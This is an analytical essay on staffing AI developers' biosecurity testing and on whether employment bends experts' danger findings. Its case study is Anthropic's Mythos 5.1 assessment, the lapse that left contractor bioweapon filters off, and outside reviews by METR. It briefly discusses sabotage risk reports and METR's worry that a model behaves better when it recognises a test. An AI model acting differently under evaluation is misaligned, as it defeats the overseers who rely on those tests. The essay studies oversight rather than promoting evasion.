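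Nonprofits have attracted people in the same way. Josh Engels, an AI safety researcher, left Google DeepMind for METR in 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He said he left because of his fears about the pace of AI. SecureBio's rapid growth in 2025 is better evidence that nonprofits can attract people who work on biology.

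Public bodies also recruit from each other. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been the top AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and AISI draws other staff from the intelligence services. When AISI pays a technical allowance that another agency doesn't, it may attract security experts from that agency. These experts stay in the public sector, but the agency that trained them has the same vacancy as if they had gone to Anthropic.

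Government staff also leave because of job cuts. The main US cyber-defence agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lost around a third of its staff in 2025, as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Dismissed staff would have left whatever AI companies paid. But the prospect of a well-paid job elsewhere may have made it easier for others to accept an offer to resign, so the effects of pay and job cuts are hard to separate. Such cuts also increase the number of experienced people companies can recruit.

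The disruption was milder in Britain. In 2026 the new government of Andy Burnham decided to abolish the department that housed AISI and move its work into a larger one, according to Computer Weekly. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, "an eternity in AI", and asked for reassurance that AISI could keep up its momentum. It's unclear whether anyone left because of the change, but it would have given specialists already considering a company's offer another reason to accept.

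It is plausible that AI companies will draw security researchers away from governments and nonprofits, because the salary difference is so large and the researchers' skills transfer easily. This is less plausible for biologists and chemists, whose salaries differ less and whose documented moves include several into public bodies or nonprofits. For both groups, the evidence so far is limited to a small number of careers.

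### Higher pay and temporary staff

The simplest remedy is to raise the pay ceiling for a few specialists. If AISI paid 20 of them £250,000 instead of £145,000, it would roughly match Anthropic's top salary for a biosecurity scientist. This would cost an extra £2.1 million a year, or about 3% of AISI's budget. AISI could probably afford it, since the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The grading system is more likely to be the obstacle, because other civil servants with equally rare skills would reasonably ask for the same pay.

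Higher salaries at AISI may most easily attract specialists who already work at a public health agency or a defence laboratory, and hiring them would leave the government with no more expertise than before. Higher pay would add to the government's expertise if it kept specialists from going to companies, brought them back, or persuaded academics to take on this kind of work.

AISI's technical allowance is the best evidence that a special pay arrangement can work. Within three years the institute had more than 100 technical staff. According to The Star, they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested and got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The allowance may not have caused this success, because AISI could also offer unusual access and a sense of public purpose, but recruiting these people on a salary of £40,000 to £75,000 would have been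 much harder.

Governments can also borrow people through secondments, in which an employer lends out a member of staff temporarily. AISI accepts staff this way. A company might lend a security researcher and keep paying their salary, so the government could get the expertise without breaking its pay rules. The government would have to keep the researcher out of decisions about their employer. Because the field has so few leading companies, this may exclude them from some of the most important work.

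Short terms have drawbacks even without conflicts of interest. If everybody stays exactly 24 months, and each replacement takes three months to recruit and another three to learn the job, each post is fully productive for 21 of every 27 months, or 78% of the time. The institute would also repeatedly lose people who remember how earlier models behaved, and keeping that knowledge was one of the main reasons for employing permanent staff. These departures matter less if the people who leave go on to other public work.

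### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain tried another remedy in October 2026, when it announced a new AI biosecurity lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million in funding, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in support. The lab will be an independent nonprofit that uses advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

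The lab is less able to pay competitive salaries than its total of up to £300 million suggests. "The companies' share is not cash," Stan (2026) wrote in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, so the lab can't use it to pay staff. OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing power, model credits (prepaid use of its models) and access through its biodefence programme. Anthropic is providing up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

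Salaries will have to come from the government's £100 million, along with laboratories, equipment and everything else, unless donors add more. Stan noted that the announcement didn't say over what period the money would be spent. If the money has to last five years, and half goes on staff who cost £200,000 each a year with pensions and taxes, the lab could employ 50 people. Over ten years it could employ 25. The government hopes philanthropists will contribute too, and their cash may help recruitment more than a much larger gift of credits would.

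The credits could still be very useful, because the lab's work depends on AI. In October, OpenAI confirmed that about 2,000 AI agents had analysed existing data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, according to the Hindustan Times. If the lab can do similar work on virus samples, it may need fewer analysts. It will still need biologists who can tell which results are right, and they are the hardest people to recruit.

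A credit also costs the company that gives it less than its face value. If a company spends 40p to provide £1 worth of model use, £100 million in credits costs it £40 million. The lab's researchers will also build their methods around the donors' models, and the lab may have to pay full price to keep using them after the credits run out. The gift still has value, but £40 million in cash might have been better for the lab, which could have spent it on salaries or on computing from any provider.

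The lab may have more freedom over pay than AISI. AISI is part of a government department, while the lab will be independent, and the Cabinet Office says it will have enough autonomy "to move with the speed and focus of a frontier AI–bio company". If that includes setting its own salaries, it could offer a biologist more than £145,000. The government announced the project without saying what the lab would pay or naming a director, site or start date.

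The lab's first tasks are detection and medicines, while an in-house domain team tests whether its company's model could help someone make a weapon. The Hindustan Times reports that one of the lab's two objectives is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and the government includes risks created by AI in the lab's research. But the government describes no role for the lab in deciding whether a model is safe to release. If the lab recruits virologists who would otherwise have tested models at AISI, Britain could end up with better defences against outbreaks but weaker scrutiny of AI companies.

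Google DeepMind's offer comes closer to supplying what the lab will lack, because its scientists and biosecurity experts are to work with the lab on research. The lab could therefore draw on company specialists without paying their salaries. The company will also "look to" provide access to its Gemini models, a looser commitment than OpenAI's. The lab is part of a £165 million national initiative. The other £65 million appears to be the money for countermeasures against pathogens that Reid (2026) described in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, which gives the sums in euros, apparently by mistake.

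Other companies have made similar gifts. In the same month, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, pledged $250 million in computing power to British AI safety research. These gifts reduce a cost that public researchers could otherwise struggle to meet. If the government would have bought the computing anyway, it can spend the savings on people. Otherwise, the researchers get more computing power but no additional specialists.

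## Whether employment bends expert judgment

Developers choose, pay and can dismiss the specialists who tell them whether a model is dangerous. This might lead to employer-aligned judgment, in which experts tend to interpret evidence in ways that suit their employer, whether or not they notice.

Suppose a virologist at a developer wrongly concludes that a new model would hardly help a novice. Her judgment is employer-aligned only if she would have rated the model as more dangerous, on the same evidence, while working for somebody else. If she thought the model was dangerous and wrote otherwise, she lied. If she misread a table, she made an error that could as easily have made her overestimate the danger. If she has believed since graduate school that novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, she would have reached the same conclusion at a university.

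Nobody can run that comparison on one person, and the virologist can't detect the effect by introspection, because this kind of bias feels like ordinary reasoning. A whole field can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to employment. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that weapons require unwritten know-how, which creates a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. If the paper is right, a belief that many biologists sincerely hold could lead companies to understate the danger, whoever employs the biologists.

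### How a lean could arise

Hiring can produce findings that suit the company even if no individual's judgment changes. A biologist who thinks the danger is hype has little reason to take a job testing for it, and one who thinks nobody should build these models is unlikely to join or stay. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that his company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He feared self-improving AI rather than weapons, but biologists with similar doubts would probably leave too. The people who remain will mostly believe that the danger is real and that their employer can manage it. They may be right, but such a team will seldom conclude that the company should stop.

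Staff often hold equity in the company, but a single finding hardly affects the value of their shares. If a delayed launch cut the value of a $900 billion company by 0.1%, an expert with $1 million in shares would lose $1,000. Losing the job would cost the expert much more, since public employers pay less. Experts can feel this pressure without any threat from a manager, because they can see that a reputation for holding up launches won't help their career.

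Release deadlines bias findings in the employer's favour even if nobody pressures the testers, because those who run out of time for elicitation will tend to understate the danger.

Staff also see unreleased models, confidential results and reports of misuse that outsiders don't. When an outside scientist criticises a finding, a staff biologist can usually reply that the critic hasn't seen the data. The reply is often fair, but staff can use it just as easily to dismiss critics who are right. A finding above the threshold also means weeks of extra work for colleagues the expert likes and trusts, while the people it might protect are strangers.

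### The argument and its premises

The case for expecting a lean rests on four premises:

1. The company gains when its experts find that a model is below a threshold.
2. The experts gain when the company does.
3. The evidence leaves room for discretion.
4. Few outsiders can check the result.

If all four are true, findings will probably fall below the threshold more often than the evidence warrants, even if everyone at the company is honest. The argument doesn't include an estimate of how much more often.

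A company can sell a model below the threshold sooner, with looser safeguards and fewer annoyed customers. Missing a real danger would hurt the company too, but it would bear only a small part of the harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, cites an estimate in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. By that estimate, the event itself would cost tens of trillions. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so even one worth $900 billion would bear less than a twentieth of a $20 trillion loss.

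A developer gains less from a low finding when less depends on it. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons, but kept the wider biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, so the finding didn't lead to looser safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also been less likely to require it to withhold a model that crosses a threshold. That gives the company less reason to want a low finding, but an accurate high finding also protects the public less.

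The argument that employment bends expert judgment is weakest in its premise about the experts' own interests. An expert who cleared a model that somebody later used in an attack would probably never recover professionally. A biosecurity team that always reports good news is also an easy target for budget cuts, so its members have some interest in finding danger. Moving the work to outside contractors doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the same company pays for it. Contractors may depend on the company's goodwill more than employees do, because the company can choose not to hire them again.

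### The finding on Claude Mythos 5.1

The premise about discretion is easy to test, because Anthropic published a fairly detailed account of how it reached its September 2026 finding on Mythos 5.1. Specialists in biological and chemical defence used the model to develop hypothetical attacks and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it was as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. CB-2 corresponds roughly to a 4.

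Two of the chemistry experts gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median score was 2. Nobody has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

With chemistry ratings of 3, 3 and 0, the median is 3 and the mean is 2, so the choice of average changes the result by a full point. The absence of a 4 is also weak evidence because the panel is so small. If one in four qualified chemists would have given the model a 4, a panel of three would include none of them 42% of the time, compared with about 6% for a panel of ten.

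In another exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise but noted that the specialists still caught technical problems the model missed. A more worried reader could conclude that the model had replaced most of what a specialist contributes, while a less worried one could respond that plant-disease specialists aren't the world-leading weapons designers that CB-2 is about.

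Other results support Anthropic's conclusion. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten, presented guesses as if they were established figures, and kept proposing the same design however people prompted it. Users who knew enough to challenge its advice tended to catch the mistakes, while others carried them forward, so the model didn't replace an expert.

Outside reviewers who examined the finding that same month thought it depended too heavily on slow, subjective work by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons. They still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. Because they relied on the evidence Anthropic had published, their agreement shows that the conclusion follows from that evidence, but not whether the company left out anything important or whether other experts would have given the same ratings.

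The reviewers also questioned a test in which the model designed RNA sequences. Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources, and they worried that these limits had lowered the model's score. The participants had been told to spend no more than two or three hours, so a similar time limit for the model is defensible. Many choices in testing have a reasonable justification like this one, but somebody with a slight bias could make ten of them in the same direction without doing anything improper.

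The wording of the CB-2 threshold gave Anthropic more discretion than any test did. Since the May 2026 rewording, a model has had to replace scarce expertise to reach CB-2, and significant help is not enough. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that its judgment on CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. That description might have put Mythos 5 over the threshold under the older wording.

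The experts appear to have reported candidly how much the model helped, and the policy writers then decided how much help counts. If anyone was biased, it was probably the policy writers, and replacing the experts with neutral ones would have changed little. Mowshowitz expects any leading company to reword a threshold when its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed a threshold when the model is obviously risky but technically below it. Anthropic's decision to keep the wider safeguards on Mythos 5.1 fits the second expectation.

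Outsiders had little chance to check any of this. Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, assessed how transparent and verifiable the documentation was, not how dangerous the models were. Rep. Casar's office listed questions about the hacking incidents that Anthropic had not fully answered, including what instructions the models received and what their reasoning records showed.

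Outsiders sometimes disagree with Anthropic when it shows them non-public material. METR, working partly from such material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. The premise that few outsiders can check Anthropic's findings holds for the biology and chemistry finding on Mythos 5.1, but not for everything the company publishes.

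### What courts, drug trials and auditors show

Other professions have worked under similar conflicts for decades, and researchers have measured the effects. One of the closest parallels to rating a model's danger is scoring an offender's risk for a court. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk scales. Some were led to believe they were working for the prosecution, and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher scores.

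The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, so the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. Differences between the two sides were larger on the scale that left more to the scorer's judgment. Since every expert read the same files, differences in the evidence can't explain the result.

A developer's experts also rate danger on a scale that leaves room for judgment. The effect could be stronger for them than for experts in court because they work for their employer for years, not for a single assignment. It could also be weaker, because a developer hires its red team to find danger, while experts in court may see it as their job to help their side.

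A rough calculation shows what a lean of that size would mean for Mythos 5.1. If experts' ratings of a model's help typically differ by about one point, and being paid by the developer lowers them by 0.85 of a point, correcting for this would raise the biology median from 2 to about 2.9 and the chemistry median from 3 to about 3.9. On these assumptions, the biology median would still be well short of 4, but the chemistry median would be so close to 4 that the conclusion about chemistry might change.

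Drug research has the longest record of studies on whether funding affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. For example, if 60% of the other studies reported favourable results, about 76% of the manufacturers' studies would.

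The manufacturers' studies did no worse on standard quality checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, but their conclusions matched their results less often. The bias probably enters through choices that those checks miss, such as which rival treatment to compare a drug with and how to describe a middling result. Anthropic's token limit and its reading of the crop exercise are similar choices. The comparison between funders isn't randomised, though, and manufacturers may simply run more trials of drugs that work.

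Companies can also mislead by choosing which results to publish. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared journal articles with the records of 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. In the journals, 94% of the trials looked positive, but by the agency's analysis, only 51% were. The researchers could make this comparison because manufacturers had to give the agency the results of every registered trial. No American agency routinely receives the results of every dangerous-capability test that an AI developer runs, so nobody could do the same for AI.

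A developer testing for danger would prefer to find no effect, which is easier to arrange than the positive result a drug company wants. In the earlier example, 25% of novices succeeded with the internet alone and 45% with the internet and the model. If those were the true success rates, a trial with 20 people in each group would reach the usual standard of statistical significance only about one time in four. A company that treated every unclear result as reassuring would therefore benefit from running small trials. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic instead treated unclear results as a reason for caution.

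Companies usually choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study in which 139 auditors at a large American firm judged several invented cases. Some imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. No fee depended on the answer, so imagining the relationship seems to have been enough to sway them. But people may be less careful with invented cases than with real ones, where mistakes can end a career.

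Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied pollution inspections in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own inspectors. The inspectors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the inspectors, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These inspectors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

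In Gujarat, as at an AI developer, a single limit separated good results from bad, and the party paying for the measurement wanted a low reading. But many of the false readings in Gujarat were probably deliberate, so the study is mainly about dishonesty. The researchers also changed several things at once, so they couldn't say how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

These studies make it likely that employment biases the judgment of developers' experts to some degree, but they give only a rough idea of how much. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI developers' staff.

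### Restraint, and an 11-month gap

Developers have made decisions that are hard to explain if their experts only tell them what they want to hear. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet because of an alarming trial and strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without proof that it was dangerous. OpenAI adopted the cautious interpretation of mixed results for GPT-6 Astra. These cases show that in-house experts can report unwelcome findings, but they don't show how often experts soften them, because the public seldom hears about concerns that staff persuaded themselves to drop.

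Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is better evidence because the company raised its own risk estimates, whereas judgment bent in an employer's favor would normally lower them. Estimates rose for two of the report's four kinds of risk, though none went above "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from models acting on bad goals from "very low" to "low". It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent hacking incidents had made it less certain.

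According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of the report, with access to internal messages and documents. The model disclosed its conflict of interest and described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and that Anthropic had blacked out an important incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. Staff were apparently able to argue successfully for the higher rating, although the evidence comes from Anthropic's own model.

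The other estimate Anthropic raised concerned known chemical and biological weapons, and it did so because of the gap in its bioweapon classifiers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the gap affected the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging that would have let staff notice. The Next Web and Mowshowitz both put the number of people with access to these platforms at roughly 50,000.

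In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated this risk as very low. It later admitted that its analysis hadn't considered the contractor platforms, and raised the rating to low.

The gap began as a mistake. During the same period, Anthropic said that it manually vetted the users it exempted from its classifiers. But outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and the screening for many of them could not have stopped even an amateur attacker. Anthropic's statement was therefore untrue of the contractors, though nobody there appears to have known that they were exempt.

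Errors that suit a company can still last longer than other errors, even if nobody's judgment is biased. When the biology classifiers on Claude Fable 5 blocked too much, customers complained at once, and Anthropic rewrote the rules within two months. Nobody complained about a classifier that blocked nothing, and the gap lasted 11 months. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic knew at launch that Fable 5 would block too much. But a company that relies on complaints to find its mistakes will mostly find the ones that annoy its customers.

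After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, as part of the job | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

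Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had good or bad purposes. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk.

That conclusion is plausible, but the review was weakest on the transcripts that mattered most. Anthropic also said an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a tester hired to break the safeguards. Such a person's questions would look like the others in the group of 378 transcripts, of which staff read 8%. If 10 of those transcripts had been real attempts at misuse, a sample of 30 would have had a 57% chance of including at least one, and the reader would still have had to recognise it. Anthropic's staff designed the review and interpreted the results, and its own model did the first reading, so bias could have entered at every step, though nothing in the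 figures shows that it did.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, and it warned that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least this bad but hadn't expected the company to disclose them. He noted that his favourable view depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst. A company can also be frank about an operational failure, such as a faulty setting, and still interpret its next model test generously.

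### The charge of exaggeration

Some critics think companies instead exaggerate the danger to attract attention or to bring about regulation that suits them. An anonymous biologist made this case in June 2026 in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on Cremieux's newsletter that called Anthropic's approach to biology a mixture of "ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering".

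The essay argues that nearly every technology can do harm, so anyone who wants to restrict one has to show that it is unusually dangerous, and that nobody has shown this for current models. It also argues that familiar examples of successful regulation mislead because people forget the rules that governments dropped, such as the old American controls that treated encryption as a munition. The biologist feared that governments would believe the company and force every model to be as restrictive as Fable 5 was at launch.

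The biologist is right about the burden on ordinary users, and Anthropic later conceded much of that point. The claim that nobody has offered evidence is too strong, because Anthropic had by then published its weapons-planning trials. A sceptic can still reasonably find trials done on paper insufficient.

The biologist also questions whether Anthropic understands biology. The main example is a list by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, of steps in drug trials that AI might soon replace. The biologist objects that drug companies have already thought of these ideas and that slow experiments, not a shortage of intelligence, hold medicine back. The criticism may well be right, but it is about Amodei's essay, not the domain team's tests. If experiments are the obstacle, they would also limit how much a model can help a weapon maker, though probably less than a drug company, which must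 also prove that its drug is safe and effective in patients.

The critics may also have conflicts of interest. Readers can't tell who employs the biologist, and the post carries an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company recruiting engineers at $300,000 a year. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, but anyone who discounts Anthropic's experts because of who pays them should apply the same rule to the critics.

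News coverage makes the companies sound more alarmed than their findings do. In February 2026, Axios quoted Anthropic in the headline *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*. Anthropic had written that its models supported such crimes "in small ways" in certain tests, and it had rated the overall risk it was assessing as low but not negligible. In September, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that scientists had used Claude to develop biological weapons, but Anthropic had claimed only that the research could support such weapons.

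The companies reply that the misuse is real. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each. A company takes more risk by publishing cases that journalists and governments can follow up than by issuing a general warning. But the report can't show how much danger remains in biology, where most of the cases were ambiguous.

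The charge about regulation is partly right. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal rules would require developers to publish a safety framework, a system card for each major release and a risk report at least every six months. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 10% of revenue at a company earning $50 million and 0.01% at one earning $50 billion. Large companies could therefore gain from rules they sincerely support. But Anthropic (2026) also proposed that compliance should give no immunity from lawsuits under state law, and that states should keep their full powers unless Congress passed a strong law. A company raising alarm mainly to protect itself would have sought at least the immunity.

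Withholding a model is more convincing than a warning because it costs the company money, but it can still be a mistake. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called Claude Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 to be initially withheld from the public entirely. GPT-2 proved harmless, though he thought the worry was reasonable at the time. He took Mythos Preview's danger much more seriously because the model could find unknown flaws in nearly all major software.

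A company could be biased toward both exaggerating and understating risk. It benefits when the public believes that AI in general is powerful enough to be dangerous, and when customers believe that the model it sells is safe. Such a bias would produce alarming essays and reassuring system cards. The domain team writes or informs the system cards, so the main worry about its work is understatement. Exaggeration is more likely in executives' speeches and in the planning of safeguards, where a team has some interest in being needed.

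### Telling a lean from honest disagreement

Two biologists who disagree about a model may both be honest. A single disputed finding therefore can't reveal bias, but a pattern across many findings can. If experts' errors are honest, later corrections should go in both directions about equally often. Five corrections in a row toward greater danger would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The August report contains only two in a row, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time, and Anthropic attributed one of those changes to uncertainty, not to an earlier mistake.

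The timing of rule changes would also help show whether employment biases judgment. If a company fixes its thresholds, test budgets and scoring before it sees a model's results, there is less room for bias. If it changes them afterwards, and nearly always in the direction that permits release, honest disagreement becomes a less likely explanation. For the May 2026 change to CB-2, the useful evidence would be what Anthropic already knew about Mythos 5 when it chose the new wording.

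The most informative test would have experts at two companies rate both companies' models. Suppose company A's experts rate their own model's help at 2.0 and company B's at 2.8, while B's experts do the reverse. Each group is then going easier on its own employer by 0.8 of a point. If A's experts instead rate both models at 2.0 and B's rate both at 2.8, the groups differ in outlook but neither favours its employer. The experts should see only transcripts, without the model's name. They may still recognise a familiar model's style, in which case a second group would have to receive false labels, as in the study of forensic experts.

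Such a test would need more people than developers now use. It would take about 22 experts in each group to detect a difference as large as the biggest in the forensic study, and about 63 to detect a moderate difference of half a standard deviation. A company can get more information from a small panel by having each person rate many transcripts, provided the panel members work separately.

Even this test would miss a bias that all the companies share because they hire the same kind of person. Detecting it would require giving the same transcripts to qualified biologists and chemists who had turned down such jobs or had taken one and left.

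## Arrangements meant to protect independent judgment

A company can guard against this bias without knowing how strong it is. It can put the experts under a different manager, ask other employees to look for flaws in their findings, or let outsiders see the evidence. Most of the record on these arrangements so far comes from Anthropic, and it deals more with whether models might act against their makers' wishes or automate research than with weapons and hacking.

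### Reporting lines and internal critics

A biologist whose manager has to launch a model on time may expect an alarming result to count against her. Reporting to someone who isn't responsible for launches removes that pressure, but she still owns shares in the company, has friends among its engineers, and already broadly trusted it when she was hired.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has stayed under the company's former head of policy, while OpenAI moved in 2026 to put research and safety under one executive. Anthropic's formal reporting line appears to protect its experts better, but at both companies the experts ultimately report to the leaders who decide on release. A separate manager can stop a finding from being softened before it reaches those leaders, but can't control what they do with it.

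Anthropic also gives some employees the job of finding fault with its work. In 2025 some of its staff wrote a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a catastrophe, and its Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the report. Anthropic published the team's criticism alongside an outside review by METR. The writers said that they largely agreed with both reviews but didn't endorse every concern. They said more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they chose to publish anyway.

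Internal critics can see nearly everything, so nobody can dismiss them for not having seen the data. But they still work for the company and probably share some blind spots with the people they criticise. Publishing the criticism helps, because readers can compare it with the document it criticises.

In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review its new risk report. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said that two of the three criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It had also cited a lack of time on the earlier occasion. A critic who starts after the company has set a publication date can record an objection but has little chance of changing the conclusion.

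### Sixteen employees and one question

A company can also protect dissent by recording it before anyone discusses it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report illustrates the problem this would solve.

Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of its researchers. Most of its tests had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, which reviewed that part of the report and saw the questions, thought a crucial one was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

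Five of the 16 gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had come to think less of the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly.

METR thought the follow-up could have nudged people towards reassuring answers, since employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

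The procedure favours a low finding even if every conversation was friendly and honest. Suppose one in five employees misread the question, some answering too high and others too low. Contacting only the five corrects their mistakes, but about two of the other 11 would also have misread the question, and their answers would stay uncorrected. Rerunning a test only after it raises an alarm also favours a low finding.

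The answer options were also so broad that an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. Employees read in the opening line that the survey would help rule a danger level in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended adding an option below 1% or accepting any percentage, and using neutral wording and a larger sample.

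These changes would require few resources. A company could also keep everyone's first answer and publish how much the answers varied. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos 5.1 when it disclosed how its chemistry experts' ratings had split.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Managers and internal critics depend on the company's leaders. OpenAI has a board committee that oversees release decisions. Anthropic has a board and an unusual second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can appoint some of its directors. The trust therefore addresses the financial conflict of interest more directly than any reporting line.

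The trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. According to The Next Web and Mowshowitz, it had not done so as of August 2026. Mowshowitz thought it should request one for at least the next report.

This doesn't show that the trustees are passive, because Anthropic itself arranged outside reviews of its August report and they may have seen no need to add another. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of the sections on misaligned models and automated research, dated 20 October and 5 November, and SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The trustees' power to seek a review would matter most if the company didn't want one, and the trust has not publicly faced that situation.

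Trustees also need to know a problem exists before they can ask about it. Anthropic's February report didn't cover the contractor platforms where the bioweapon classifiers were off, so even a trustee who read it carefully would have found no hint of the problem.

### Reviewers who see the unredacted report

Outside reviewers who get access to confidential material can answer the objection that critics haven't seen the data. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its 2025 pilot sabotage risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages left out of the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

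In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with Anthropic's reasoning. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and it noted some minor bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

Its May review was harsher, finding that the section on automated research didn't adequately support the claim of very low risk. Apart from the survey, its main criticism was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research direction.

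METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. The evidence from public use could not have existed before the release. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and rated some of the problems as critical if the answers weren't good enough. A review before the launch could therefore have been much harsher.

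This review took about nine weeks from the day METR received the non-public material, and was published three months after the model was released. The two reviews of the August report came out roughly 10 and 12 weeks after it. Reviews on this timetable can improve the next assessment, but they can't reduce the pressure on experts facing a release deadline. METR has also tried assessing companies on a regular schedule instead of one model at a time, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers models that companies use internally.

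The first of two changes after the May review was minor and would not make the survey better evidence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report to say that one employee had never answered directly, and to describe the assumed improvements to the model's tools as "modest", as the survey had.

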